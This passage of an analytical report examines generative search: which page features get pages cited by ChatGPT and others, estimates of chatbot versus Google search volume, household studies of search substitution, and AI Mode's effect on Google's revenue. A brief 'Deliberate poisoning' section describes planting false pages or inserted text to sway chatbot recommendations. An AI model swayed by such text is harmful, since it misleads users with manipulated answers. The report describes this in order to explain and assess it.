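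Chen and Koudas tested this advice on 12,038 pages that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity had cited in answers to questions about home internet services. They compared all the pages with each other, then compared each page only with others on the same website, taking the pages' other features into account.

| Feature | Difference in citations, all pages | Difference in citations, same website |
|---|---|---|
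| Frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |

All four features appear to help in a comparison across all websites, because successful websites use them more, but none has a statistically significant effect within a website. Blocks of frequently asked questions, for example, appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter. A consultant who compared pages across websites would mistake the effect of a website's popularity for an effect of the block.

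Pages whose text closely matched the questions were cited more often. A title that matched better by one standard deviation, a typical difference between pages, went with 14.1% more citations, and a paragraph that matched better by one standard deviation went with 15.5% more. The same pattern appeared in a second set of questions, about business software. A museum that wants chatbots to cite its page should therefore probably write "Is the museum open on Mondays?" above a plain answer. But this was not an experiment on live pages, so the pages with better-matching titles may have differed in other ways.

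Even good wording has a limited effect. All the page features together explained 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website, while the pages' place in ChatGPT's own search results explained 32%. Earlier experiments often missed this because they gave the model a fixed set of pages and tested only which ones it cited. Tannenbaum describes one from 2026, by Bajemon and Rochet, in which general scores of page quality barely predicted a page's place among the citations, but relevance to the particular question predicted it much better. Chen and Koudas cite a benchmark in which most methods of generative engine optimization were useless or harmful, while conventional search optimization still worked.

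A company's reputation can influence a chatbot's choice more than anything on its page. In one experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT descriptions of competing products and told it that the brand names had been assigned at random. The same description reached the model's top three in 80% of answers under one name and in 39% under another.

### Deliberate poisoning

Someone who wants to mislead a chatbot can publish false pages on a subject that few other websites cover, or add text to a page meant to sway the model rather than inform the reader. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that use AI to write "best of" lists that rank their own product first. Chen and Koudas cite experiments in which inserted text moved a product up a chatbot's recommendations.

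A single bad page can be enough to cause a false answer, even if nobody wrote it to deceive an AI system. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but only one contained this claim, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

A search system can limit manipulation by favouring established publishers, but this also shuts out small, honest websites. It can require several sources to agree, although a network like the one NPR found could publish the same claim on several pages. It can also withhold answers while a story is developing, and Google may already be doing this. Grossman and colleagues found an Overview for only 4.8% of queries that had begun trending within the past five days, compared with 12.7% of those that had been trending for longer.

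## Do people who use chatbots search less on Google and other engines?

People who start using a chatbot probably search less on Google and similar engines after a few months, but researchers disagree about how much of the decline the chatbot causes. The best-designed test found no detectable change overall, but a decline of about a third among people who had searched little before. Nearly all ChatGPT users still use Google, and Google's total number of queries is growing.

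### What market share figures leave out

StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic, put Google's share of search at about 90% in May 2026. The figure compares conventional search engines only with each other. If Google, Bing and the rest each lost half their searches to ChatGPT, Google's share would still be about 90%. StatCounter also calculates share from the visits that search engines send to websites running its counter, so it misses zero-click searches. A chatbot that sends few visits would have a tiny share even if StatCounter included it.

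Measuring chatbots' share of searches requires deciding which prompts count as searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024) reports an early estimate by Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro, who counted every prompt, even a request to shorten an email. He estimated that Google had 83.5% of searches in October 2024 and ChatGPT had 4.3%, with YouTube, Bing and several social networks among the rest. The estimate left out apps.

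Estimates of ChatGPT's search volume relative to Google's can differ fourfold depending on how a search is defined. In *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, the search consultant Stox started from 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in July 2025 and 13.7 billion Google searches a day (Google's announced total of 5 trillion a year divided by 365). Stox then applied several definitions of a search. The first two in this table come from an OpenAI and Harvard study of 1.5 million conversations.

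| What counts as a ChatGPT search | Date | ChatGPT's volume as a share of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for facts, products or recipes | July 2025 | 4% |
| Those, plus requests for advice | July 2025 | 9% |
| Anything people traditionally used Google for, including translation and help with code | July 2025 | 12% |
| Every prompt | July 2025 | 18% |
| Prompts that lead ChatGPT to search the web (OpenAI's figure) | November 2026 | about 20% |

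Stox prefers the 12% figure, arguing that people have long used Google for more than looking up facts. This choice is reasonable if the aim is to find out which Google searches ChatGPT could replace, but the figure depends on Stox's own sorting of the categories.

### OpenAI's one-fifth figure

The last row comes from Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product. In early November 2026 he said in an interview that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" were roughly one-fifth of Google's, according to Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. That doesn't give ChatGPT a fifth of the market. For every 100 Google queries there would be 20 on ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's share of the two combined is:

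20 / (100 + 20) = 1/6, or about 17%

Google would have the other 83%. Adding Bing and other engines to the total would lower both shares.

Fry described a search in two ways that don't match. The first was any question for which ChatGPT searches the web. The second, quoted by Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, was "basically anything" for which people would traditionally have used a search engine. A request for the meaning of a word fits the second description but often not the first, because ChatGPT can answer it from memory. Shi and colleagues note that OpenAI leaves such requests out. The figure therefore misses some questions that people used to ask Google, and includes some that they would never have put to a search engine but that ChatGPT searched the web to answer.

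The figure also depends on whether OpenAI counts users' questions or the search queries ChatGPT writes to answer them. Fry's wording suggests it counts questions. If it counts queries, and ChatGPT writes about four per question, as Chen and Koudas found in their tests, the ratio to Google's total would fall from a fifth to about a twentieth. Fry didn't give Google's total or specify a period or region, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the calculation.

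As a rough check, if Google's volume had stayed at 13.7 billion searches a day, a fifth would be 2.7 billion, or about 19 billion a week. Spread over ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that is 16 web searches per person per week. In mid-2025, about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or 26 each. At that rate, about 60% of messages would now have to trigger a web search, and more if Google's volume has grown. This is possible if people send more messages than they did then, or if ChatGPT searches the web much more readily. Ehsan points out that it searches for many prompts without the user asking. OpenAI can therefore raise the figure by changing the model, even if nobody moves any questions from Google to ChatGPT.

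Fry also said that ChatGPT had "gone from one billion to 1.2 in just the last two months". Although the interview was about search, he was referring to weekly users rather than searches, since he went on to speak of 100 million more users in each of two 30-day periods. The figure also can't be daily searches, because 1.2 billion a day would be about 9% of Google's 13.7 billion. The growth rate is uncertain because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already given the figure of 1.2 billion on 29 September, and according to Ehsan the company never said when it passed one billion.

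### Most ChatGPT users still use Google

Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found that 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google. In Shi and colleagues' data on American households, the share using Google in a given month stayed near 49% from October 2024 to July 2025, while the share using ChatGPT rose from 4.6% to a peak of about 7.9%. Few people, then, have given up Google altogether. But these figures can't show whether people search less, because someone who went from 35 Google searches a week to 20 would still count as a Google user.

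Google's own statements are about the total number of searches. On 28 October 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that queries were growing faster, year on year, than at any time in the past five years. Fry's statement doesn't contradict this, since both services can grow at once. The total can also grow even if ChatGPT users search less than they did. In mid-2025, if the roughly 8% of American households that used ChatGPT had each cut their searches by 39%, the total would have fallen by only about 3%, assuming that they had searched as much as everyone else. Growth among other users could easily offset that. ChatGPT has many more users now, so a similar cut per person would be harder to offset.

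Some of Google's growth may also come from its own chatbot-like service, AI Mode. Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October 2026 data. The average number of prompts per AI Mode session had more than doubled since January. If Google counts every follow-up prompt as a query, its total rises when people hold longer conversations, even if they don't use Google more often. Searches that move to AI Mode are lost to conventional search but stay with Google, though Alphabet says it earns less from each of them.

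### What happens after a household starts using ChatGPT

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether chatbots replace searches. Shi and colleagues did this with records from Comscore, a market research company that logs the web addresses a panel of American households loads on desktop computers. They followed 45,386 households that loaded at least four pages in every month from October 2024 to July 2025. They counted every load of a Google, Bing or Yahoo results page as a search, including repeats. Comscore doesn't record what people type into ChatGPT, so the researchers used the addresses that ChatGPT's website requests in the background to work out when conversations took place.

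A household counted as an adopter from the first of at least three consecutive weeks of ChatGPT use, and 1,008 households qualified. The researchers compared each week's new adopters with households that would adopt later but had not done so yet:

change due to adoption = (adopters' searches now − adopters' searches in the week before adoption) − (later adopters' searches now − later adopters' searches in that same earlier week)

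If adopters go from 35 searches a week to 25, while households that have yet to adopt go from 35 to 38, the estimated change is −10 − 3, or −13 searches a week. Subtracting the second group's change removes the influence of anything that affects both groups, such as a holiday or an election. Shi and colleagues left out households that never adopted, because their habits may differ in other ways.

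The table gives the estimated change in searches per household per week. It also separates earlier adopters from later ones, divided at 5 February 2025, when OpenAI made ChatGPT's web search available to people without an account.

| Weeks since adoption | All adopters | Adopted before 5 February | Adopted on or after 5 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +8.8 | +13.0 | +6.2 |
| 4 to 19 | −5.7 | −0.5 | −14.8 |
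| 20 to 30 | −13.8 | −13.7 | not reported |
| Searches per week before adoption | 35.3 | 37.2 | 34.3 |

Searches rose by about a quarter in the first month and then fell. By weeks 20 to 30 they were down by 13.8 a week, or 39% of the level before adoption. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 13% to 65%. This estimate also seems to come almost entirely from the 366 households that adopted ChatGPT before February, since few others had used it that long when the data ended.

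The 642 later adopters cut back on searching sooner. In weeks 4 to 19 they searched about 15 fewer times a week, while the earlier adopters had hardly changed. This is consistent with web access making ChatGPT a better substitute for a search engine, because the later adopters had web access from their first week, whatever kind of account they used. But the two groups' searches had moved differently in the weeks before adoption (p = 0.023), so the groups may have differed in some other way. Shi and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

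The main weakness of this design is that households choose when to adopt ChatGPT. A job hunt that begins in March may lead someone both to start using ChatGPT and to search Google more. When the person finds work in June, the searches drop again. The data would show a rise and then a fall after adoption even if ChatGPT had no effect on searching. Comparing adopters with later adopters doesn't solve this, because the later adopters were not looking for work in March. If job hunts explained everything, searches would probably have started to climb before adoption, and Shi and colleagues found no significant sign of that among adopters as a whole. But a new need can arise in the same week that someone starts using ChatGPT, so the researchers describe the 39% as a change that accompanies adoption and do not claim that ChatGPT caused it.

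### When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to everyone

On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. This allows a stronger test, because OpenAI chose the date and users gained access regardless of what else was happening in their lives. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini chatbot but not ChatGPT, over the 18 weeks before the change and the 25 weeks starting with it.

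The first group's ChatGPT use rose relative to the second's, but its conventional searches did not measurably change. The estimated change was 0.00 searches a week, with a margin of error of nearly four in either direction, so a modest fall or rise is still possible.

The average combined different responses from light and heavy searchers. Shi and colleagues divided the households at 18.5 searches a week, the midpoint for households that gained access. Among the lighter searchers, searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 35.8%. Among the heavier searchers, the estimate was a rise of 2.9 a week, well within the margin of error. The difference between the two groups was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.038).

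One possible reason is that the two groups search for different things. Before the change, lighter searchers more often went from search engines to online tools and brand websites, while heavier searchers more often went to social media and adult sites. ChatGPT can solve an equation or list a phone's features, so it can more easily replace visits to tools and brand sites. Consistent with this, visits from search engines to online tools fell by about 46% after the change, and visits to brand sites fell by about 27%. Both estimates are weak because they only just pass a lenient significance test and disappear under another estimation method.

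The fall in searches among lighter searchers looks too large to be explained by the recorded increase in their ChatGPT use. They held only 0.11 more ChatGPT sessions a week, so each extra session would have had to replace 34 searches. The mismatch is probably partly because the session count misses most conversations held without an account, which is how these households used ChatGPT. Some sessions they would have held anyway may also have begun to replace searches once ChatGPT could search the web. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the fall.

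The result for all households is also less settled than it looks, because it evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers analyse the data. PPC Land reported in July 2026 that an earlier version of the same paper had found an average fall of 9.4%, reaching 17.0% after twenty weeks. The November version uses the same panel and ten months but finds no detectable overall change.

Even if adding web search to ChatGPT truly had no effect, ChatGPT itself could still have reduced the use of conventional search. The test measures only what web search added for people who already used ChatGPT, and they may have moved many of their questions there before February. The comparison group used Gemini, so if Gemini users were also searching less, the test would not detect an equal fall among ChatGPT users.

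Both designs cover only desktop computers in American homes, and only up to July 2025. Someone who switches from searching on a laptop to searching on a phone therefore appears to search less, while someone who uses the ChatGPT app instead of Google on a phone isn't counted as replacing searches. The panel probably captures only a small part of ChatGPT use. In July 2025 it recorded about 215,000 messages to ChatGPT, equal to 3.5% of an average month's Google queries, whereas the figure from Stox's worldwide totals for the same month is 18%. The gap is partly due to messages missing from the records, but use on phones, at work and in other countries probably contributes too. As Search Engine Journal points out, the data also end before AI Mode reached its current scale.

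### How often a ChatGPT session leads to a website

When ChatGPT replaces a search, the user is less likely to visit another website. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one recorded visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it. The figure for Google was 9.6%.

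The two percentages have different units, since a ChatGPT session is a whole conversation that may include many questions, while a Google query is a single search. Counting individual ChatGPT messages widens the gap, because only 1.3% of them were followed by a visit in July 2025. But many sessions involved no web search, so they gave the user no link to follow. The gap remained when the researchers compared the same household's use of both services, and also when they compared sessions that took place amid similar browsing.

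In total, Google sent these households to other websites about 187 times as often as ChatGPT did. Stox got almost the same ratio, 190, from the traffic logs of 76,000 websites. The share of ChatGPT sessions that sent people to other websites rose from 2.6% at the start of the period to a peak of 6.7%.

ChatGPT also sent people to different kinds of websites than Google did. Reference works' share of referrals was 13 percentage points larger from ChatGPT than from Google, and online tools' share was 9 points larger. Social media's share was 16 points smaller, and that of websites funded by advertising was 27.5 points smaller. Overall, ChatGPT's referrals were spread over more websites than Google's, with less going to giants such as Reddit and Amazon. This was because different households favoured different sites. Within individual households that followed at least five links a week from each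 service, visits from ChatGPT were concentrated on fewer sites than those from Google.

### Do chatbots replace searches or add to them?

Two earlier studies of Comscore data came to opposite conclusions. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) concluded that chatbots replace searches. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the two can go together.

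Padilla and colleagues followed 2,041 people who started using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard between December 2022 and December 2023. The number of searches these people made did not change for about five months, then fell to 21.7% below its earlier level, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. They had made about 33 searches a week, so they were making about seven fewer. Searches containing words such as "how" or "why" declined, but people kept typing the names of websites into Google to reach them, which makes sense because almost none of those chatbots could search the web or offer links. The number of search advertisements people saw did not fall significantly, which the researchers connect with the searches for site names.

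Gholami and colleagues studied 4,394 people who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. Their searches jumped when they adopted it and then gradually declined, while the number of different websites they visited stayed higher than before. The search estimates were noisy, especially from the eighth week on, and the researchers say it is hard to draw a firm causal conclusion from them.

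A change in the chatbots can't explain the disagreement. The two adoption periods overlap, and in both of them most chatbots answered from memory.

The length of the studies explains much more of the difference in results. Gholami and colleagues found no fall in searches, but their study stopped 12 weeks after adoption, and the fall that Padilla and colleagues found began at about week 20. Shi and colleagues found that the same set of households searched more in the first month and less later on. Padilla and colleagues think that people need time to learn which questions a chatbot handles well.

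Timing doesn't explain why two of the studies found an early rise and the third did not, but the definition of adoption may. All three studies required three consecutive weeks of chatbot use, and people are more likely to meet that condition when they are using their computers heavily. Padilla and colleagues noticed this in their data. In the first three weeks after adoption, their adopters' activity on email, shopping and news sites rose by about 23%, although using a chatbot gives people no obvious reason to check their email. Padilla and colleagues adjusted their search estimates for this activity, Gholami and colleagues adjusted only for email, and Shi and colleagues made no such adjustment in their adoption estimates. Shi and colleagues found an early rise of 25%, close to that 23%, so some or most of it may reflect time spent at the computer rather than searches prompted by a chatbot.

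Gholami and colleagues also found that adopters made about 6.6 more searches in weeks when they visited a chatbot once than in weeks when they didn't visit one. But someone planning a move or comparing mortgages will use both tools more that week. That person might have searched even more without the chatbot, so the correlation can't show whether the chatbot added searches or replaced some.

Their third set of data has a similar problem. They recorded the browsing of 308 people from May 2025 onwards and found that chatbot users mostly used a chatbot in the same browsing session as a search engine. Shi and colleagues likewise found that people used a search engine within half an hour in 79% of ChatGPT sessions. But most browsing sessions include a search anyway, and the typical session with a search engine lasted nearly two hours, so the two uses could be unrelated. Someone could look up the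 weather and ask a chatbot for a recipe an hour later. When people switched from one to the other and didn't switch back, 60% of the switches were from the search engine to the chatbot.

The 308 people's conversations also show why chatbot use can grow much faster than searching declines. In about a third of the conversations, people asked the chatbot to create something, such as a piece of text, which a search engine could not have done. In most of the rest, people wanted information, but only about 4% of those conversations were simple factual questions, while in around 60% people asked for an explanation. They might once have searched Google for that explanation, or they might never have looked for it.

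The two studies that followed people for more than 20 weeks both found that people searched less when they used chatbots. Searches fell by 21.7% with the chatbots of 2023 and by 39% with ChatGPT in 2025. This could mean that chatbots now replace more searches because they can look things up, but the difference could also be due to chance, since 21.7% is well within the margin of error of the 39% estimate.

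## Can search engines offer AI answers without losing revenue?

Google has so far offered AI answers without losing search revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, more than two years after it put AI answers on its results pages, its search revenue was 12% higher than a year earlier. But growth had slowed from 17% in the previous quarter, and Google said that AI Mode earned less per query than ordinary search. Baidu, China's largest search engine, added AI answers faster than it found ways to sell advertising in them, and its advertising revenue fell.

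### From Bing's chatbot to Google's new search box

Microsoft moved first, adding a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, because it had little to lose. Bing had about 3% of the world's searches by StatCounter's count, and Microsoft told investors that each percentage point gained in the search advertising market would be worth $2 billion in revenue. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Financial Times that the gross margin of search would now "drop forever". This was a bigger problem for Google, because it got more than half its revenue from search.

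Two years later, Bing's share was about 4%. Microsoft's revenue from search and news advertising rose from about $12 billion in the year to June 2023 to about $14 billion in the year to June 2025. This $2 billion increase is close to what Microsoft had promised from one extra percentage point of market share, but Google's search revenue grew faster over the same period. The chatbot made Bing somewhat larger but didn't visibly take revenue from Google.

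Google's first response was Bard. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly 8% of its share value in one day after Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement (Silverio, *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?*, 2026). Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023 as a separate website without ads, so it earned nothing but also took no space from the ads on results pages. Google later renamed it Gemini, and by October 2026 it had a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

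AI Overviews, which Google launched in the United States in May 2024, were riskier because they appear on the pages where Google makes its money. ThePrint reported that Google had started showing ads in them by October 2024. A year later, in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that searches with an Overview earned money at approximately the same rate as other searches. Google has not published the data behind this claim.

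AI Mode, which opened to everyone in the United States in May 2025, went further by replacing the whole results page, including its ad space. Google was slow to put ads in AI Mode. In early 2026 the company was still testing them below the answers, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*.

In May 2026, Google redesigned its search box to expand for long questions and accept pictures, videos and files. EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026) calls this Google's biggest search redesign in 25 years. EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott thinks the purpose is to convince people that they don't need to go elsewhere for AI answers.

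The redesign made AI Mode part of ordinary searching, and more than a billion people were soon using it. In September, Battelle argued in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (2026) that Google had fitted AI into both its product and its business model. Six weeks later, Google's financial results were the first official sign that this was only partly true.

### How a search earns money

A search engine's advertising revenue is the product of four things:

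revenue = queries × share of queries with ads × ad clicks per query with ads × price per click

The figures in this table are invented, but the total for the results page is close to what Google really earns per search.

| | Results page | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of queries with ads | 20% | 10% |
| Ad clicks per query with ads | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Price per click | $1.00 | $1.25 |
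| Revenue | $50 | $25 |

An AI answer can raise or lower each of these numbers. The number of queries falls if one reply replaces three searches, and rises if people ask follow-up questions or bring questions they would never have typed into a search engine. Pichai says queries in AI Mode are on average three times as long as traditional ones.

The share of queries with ads tends to fall. Someone who asks whether a loveseat fits into a van is still a few steps from buying one, and fewer advertisers bid for that question than for "buy loveseat". Marketers call such early questions "upper funnel", and Schindler says many AI Mode queries are upper funnel. An ad may still make sense later in the conversation, for example when the user learns that the loveseat won't fit and asks for a smaller one.

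Ad clicks per query depend on where the ads appear and whether the user still needs anything. A full answer may leave no reason to click on a furniture shop's ad, although one experiment found that AI Overviews did not change ad clicks. The price per click could well rise. A shopper who clicks after a long conversation has probably ruled out most alternatives and is more likely to buy, so the click is worth more to the shop. But advertisers will pay more only once they have seen the sales.

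### What an AI answer costs

In early 2023, the cost of running a language model looked like the bigger threat. In February, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. Reuters also cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that an ordinary Google search cost about a fifth of a cent, which would put an exchange with a language model at about 2 cents.

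Google can't easily absorb an extra cost of 1.8 cents per search. Its search revenue in 2025 was about $225 billion, or at most 4.5 cents for each of the 5 trillion or more searches it says it handles in a year. The extra cost would have taken 40% of that revenue if it applied to every search.

Pichai (2024) said that Google had cut the cost of a query with an AI Overview by more than 90% in 18 months. If such a query had cost 2 cents at the start, it would have cost less than 0.2 cents by October 2024, about the same as Morgan Stanley's figure for an ordinary search. Pichai later reported in *Q4 earnings call* that the cost of serving Google's Gemini models fell by 78% per unit during 2025. Multiplying the two reductions would give false precision, because the second covers every use of Gemini and Google has never published the cost of an answer in cents.

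Google keeps costs down partly by using small models. AI Mode runs on its Flash models, which Battelle describes as orders of magnitude cheaper than the most capable ones. Battelle had expected AI answers to cost too much for Google to offer them free to all its users, but now considers that a mistake. An AI Mode answer must still cost more than a list of links, because it involves several searches and a long text. But saving even a cent per answer would matter less to Google than losing an ad click, which is worth a dollar in the hypothetical example.

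### Alphabet's third quarter of 2026

Growth in Google's search revenue sped up while AI Overviews and AI Mode were spreading, then slowed. The figures up to the second quarter of 2026 come from Search Engine Journal.

| Quarter | Search revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $50.7 billion | 10% |
| Q2 2025 | $54.2 billion | 12% |
| Q3 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% |
| Q4 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% |
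| Q1 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% |
| Q2 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| Q3 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% |

*Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that analysts had expected $64.85 billion for the last of these quarters. Revenue fell short, which was alarming because Google also announced its fastest query growth in five years. On the earnings call of 28 October, an analyst asked why faster query growth wasn't producing faster revenue growth. Schindler replied, in part, that AI Mode queries were growing strongly and had "lower monetization".

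He put other causes first, the largest of which was currency. Google earns much of its revenue abroad and reports it in dollars, so a stronger dollar reduces the total. Exchange rates had helped at the start of the year, when Google described a "strong FX tailwind" behind its 19% growth, Search Engine Journal reported. Asian retailers had also cut their advertising after the European Union ended a customs exemption for cheap parcels, and spending by media companies had returned to normal after the football World Cup.

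Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, added that the year-over-year comparison had become harder by about three percentage points, because growth had already picked up in late 2025. Measuring growth over two years removes much of this effect. By that measure, search revenue growth slowed from about 30% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 28% in the third, a much milder slowdown than the fall from 17% to 12% in year-over-year growth.

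Google's explanation is harder to square with the figures for ad clicks in Alphabet's formal quarterly report. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, gives the changes from a year earlier:

- Paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the first nine months.
- The price per click rose 4% in both periods.

An 8% increase in clicks and a 4% increase in prices raise revenue by about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). The nine-month figure implies that clicks had grown by 12% or 13% in the first half of the year, so nearly all of the slowdown came from clicks. A stronger dollar lowers the dollar price of clicks abroad but doesn't reduce their number. Currency can therefore be the main cause only if prices in local currencies began rising faster at about the same time and offset its effect.

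Slower growth in clicks alongside faster growth in queries suggests that AI answers leave people fewer reasons to click on ads, but does not prove it. Alphabet's count of paid clicks also includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and its app store, and a drop in demand from Asian retailers could also reduce clicks. Google didn't say how fast queries grew and, as Gadget Hacks points out, has not said whether follow-up questions in AI Mode count towards the total.

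### What the fall in the share price does and doesn't say about search

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*. Rijo (2026) put the loss in market value at $482 billion in *Is AI Mode doomed?*. Investors had received several other pieces of news on the same evening, though headlines blamed AI Mode for the fall.

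Alphabet's net income fell by 24% because of its shares in other companies, not because of search. It recorded a loss of $8.66 billion on those shares, after a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier. Operating income, which excludes such gains and losses, rose by 30% to $40.58 billion.

Another was the scale of Alphabet's spending. Capital expenditure more than doubled to $51.4 billion, and free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative $9.1 billion, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Its data centres answer searches and also serve the customers of Google Cloud, whose revenue rose by 103%.

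Search was the main disappointment in Alphabet's revenue figures. It fell short of expectations by $1.5 billion, while Google Cloud beat its forecast by $1.1 billion and total revenue fell short by only about $0.4 billion.

Most of the immediate fall probably came before Schindler's remark about AI Mode. The shares were already down about 9% within an hour of the market's close, according to ABC News' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) began half an hour after the close. If the October call kept to that schedule, Schindler would have taken analysts' questions near the end of that first hour or later. Investors were therefore mainly reacting to the published figures, although his answer may have added to the next day's fall.

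Investors have also been wrong about this before. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in May 2025, after an Apple executive said searches in Apple's browser had declined because people were turning to AI. Google's search revenue then grew faster in each of the next four quarters.

### How much AI Mode could cost Google

An illustration shows how a format with a small share of queries can noticeably slow revenue. Suppose that Google's queries grow by 15% in a year, that 6.8% of them move to a format that earns half as much, and that nothing else changes. (The 6.8% is Similarweb's estimate of AI Mode's share, but the other two figures are invented.) Revenue then changes by a factor of:

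1.15 × (0.932 × 1 + 0.068 × 0.5) = 1.15 × 0.966 ≈ 1.11

Revenue grows by 11% instead of 15%. If 26% of the queries moved within the year, revenue would not grow at all.

The calculation treats every query in the new format as one that Google would otherwise have answered with an ordinary results page. Schindler disputes this. He said on the October call that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them. A new query adds revenue even if it earns little. In general, AI Mode raises Google's revenue if:

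share of AI Mode queries that are new > 1 − (revenue per AI Mode query / revenue per ordinary query)

If queries in the new format earn half the usual revenue, the format raises total revenue only if more than half of them are new, meaning that people would not otherwise have made them. If they earn a quarter, more than three quarters must be new. In the illustration, about 8 of every 115 queries are in the new format. If 5 of those 8 are new, Google would have had 110 ordinary queries without the format, and its revenue would have grown by 10%. The format then adds one percentage point to revenue growth, rather than subtracting four as it would if none of the 8 were new.

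Schindler's two statements can both be true in two ways. AI Mode may have reduced search revenue even though most of its queries were new, in which case it must earn less than half as much per query as the searches it replaced. Or Schindler may only have been explaining why revenue had grown more slowly than queries, as the analyst had asked. Extra queries that earn little widen that gap without reducing Google's revenue. Outsiders can't tell which is right because, as Southern noted in Search Engine Journal, Google doesn't disclose how much of its revenue comes from AI features and how much from traditional search ads.

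The effect of AI Mode on Google's revenue also depends on what people would do without it. Some would go back to typing short queries and looking at ads, but others would ask ChatGPT, and Google would earn nothing from them. If an AI Mode query earns half as much as an ordinary search, Google loses money on people who would otherwise have searched the old way but gains money on those who would have used ChatGPT.

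### Will new advertisements close the gap?

The history of AI Overviews supports the view that the revenue gap is temporary. Google launched them without ads, added ads within months, and a year later said that they earned as much as other searches. AI Mode is at an earlier stage. On the October call, Google announced that it was extending ads in AI Mode to more countries and introducing "multi-turn" ads, which can appear as a conversation continues, in the United States. In November, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) reported four sponsored placements in a single AI Mode answer for shoppers, including ads for local shops.

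Google went through a similar change in the 2010s, when people moved from computers to phones. Small screens had less room for ads, and advertisers paid less for a click. Google's average price per click fell for several years, but its revenue kept rising because people searched and clicked much more. Long AI Mode queries could also make ads more valuable, since a furniture shop learns far more from "a loveseat under 180 cm that fits in a van" than from "loveseat".

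*Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (Forrester, 2026) argues that AI Mode is the only reason Google gave for the October slowdown that isn't temporary. The other reasons should pass, since exchange rates move in both directions and a World Cup distorts only one year's comparisons.

Those who expect lasting harm argue that an AI answer is a worse place to sell things. An ad on a results page is one more link for people to choose from, but an AI answer makes the choice for them. Google could add more ads, but it risks making the answers less useful now that users can easily open ChatGPT instead. It had no comparable rival when it filled phone screens with ads. The redesigned search box makes the problem more urgent by sending more people to AI Mode. Google's figures showed AI Mode queries doubling every quarter, so they could soon make up a much larger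 share of all searches.

Some advertisers are already spending less on search ads. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, relays a New York Times interview with Marshall Evans, a marketer who cut one client's search ad spending from $2,000 to $500 a month over a year and moved the money to Reddit and streaming services. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told the newspaper that Google was turning the best business in the world into one without the same advantages. Silverio similarly concludes that AI has made the search market bigger but has shrunk Google's share of it and made each search harder to earn money from.

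The anecdotes are weak evidence compared with the totals. Advertisers as a group paid for 8% more clicks and 4% more per click. Landymore also mentions that search has fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, but that happened because Google Cloud doubled in size. If Google Cloud had not grown in the past year, search would still have brought in about 57% of Alphabet's revenue.

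The slowdown in clicks is better evidence for lasting harm, but it covers only one quarter. A temporary gap looks somewhat more likely, because Google has only begun to sell ads in AI Mode and has closed such a gap before. A second or third quarter in which queries grow faster and paid clicks grow more slowly would be a good reason to change that view. Reported revenue growth alone would be a poor test, since Ashkenazi expects the harder comparison to hold it down in the fourth quarter as well.

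### Advertising in ChatGPT

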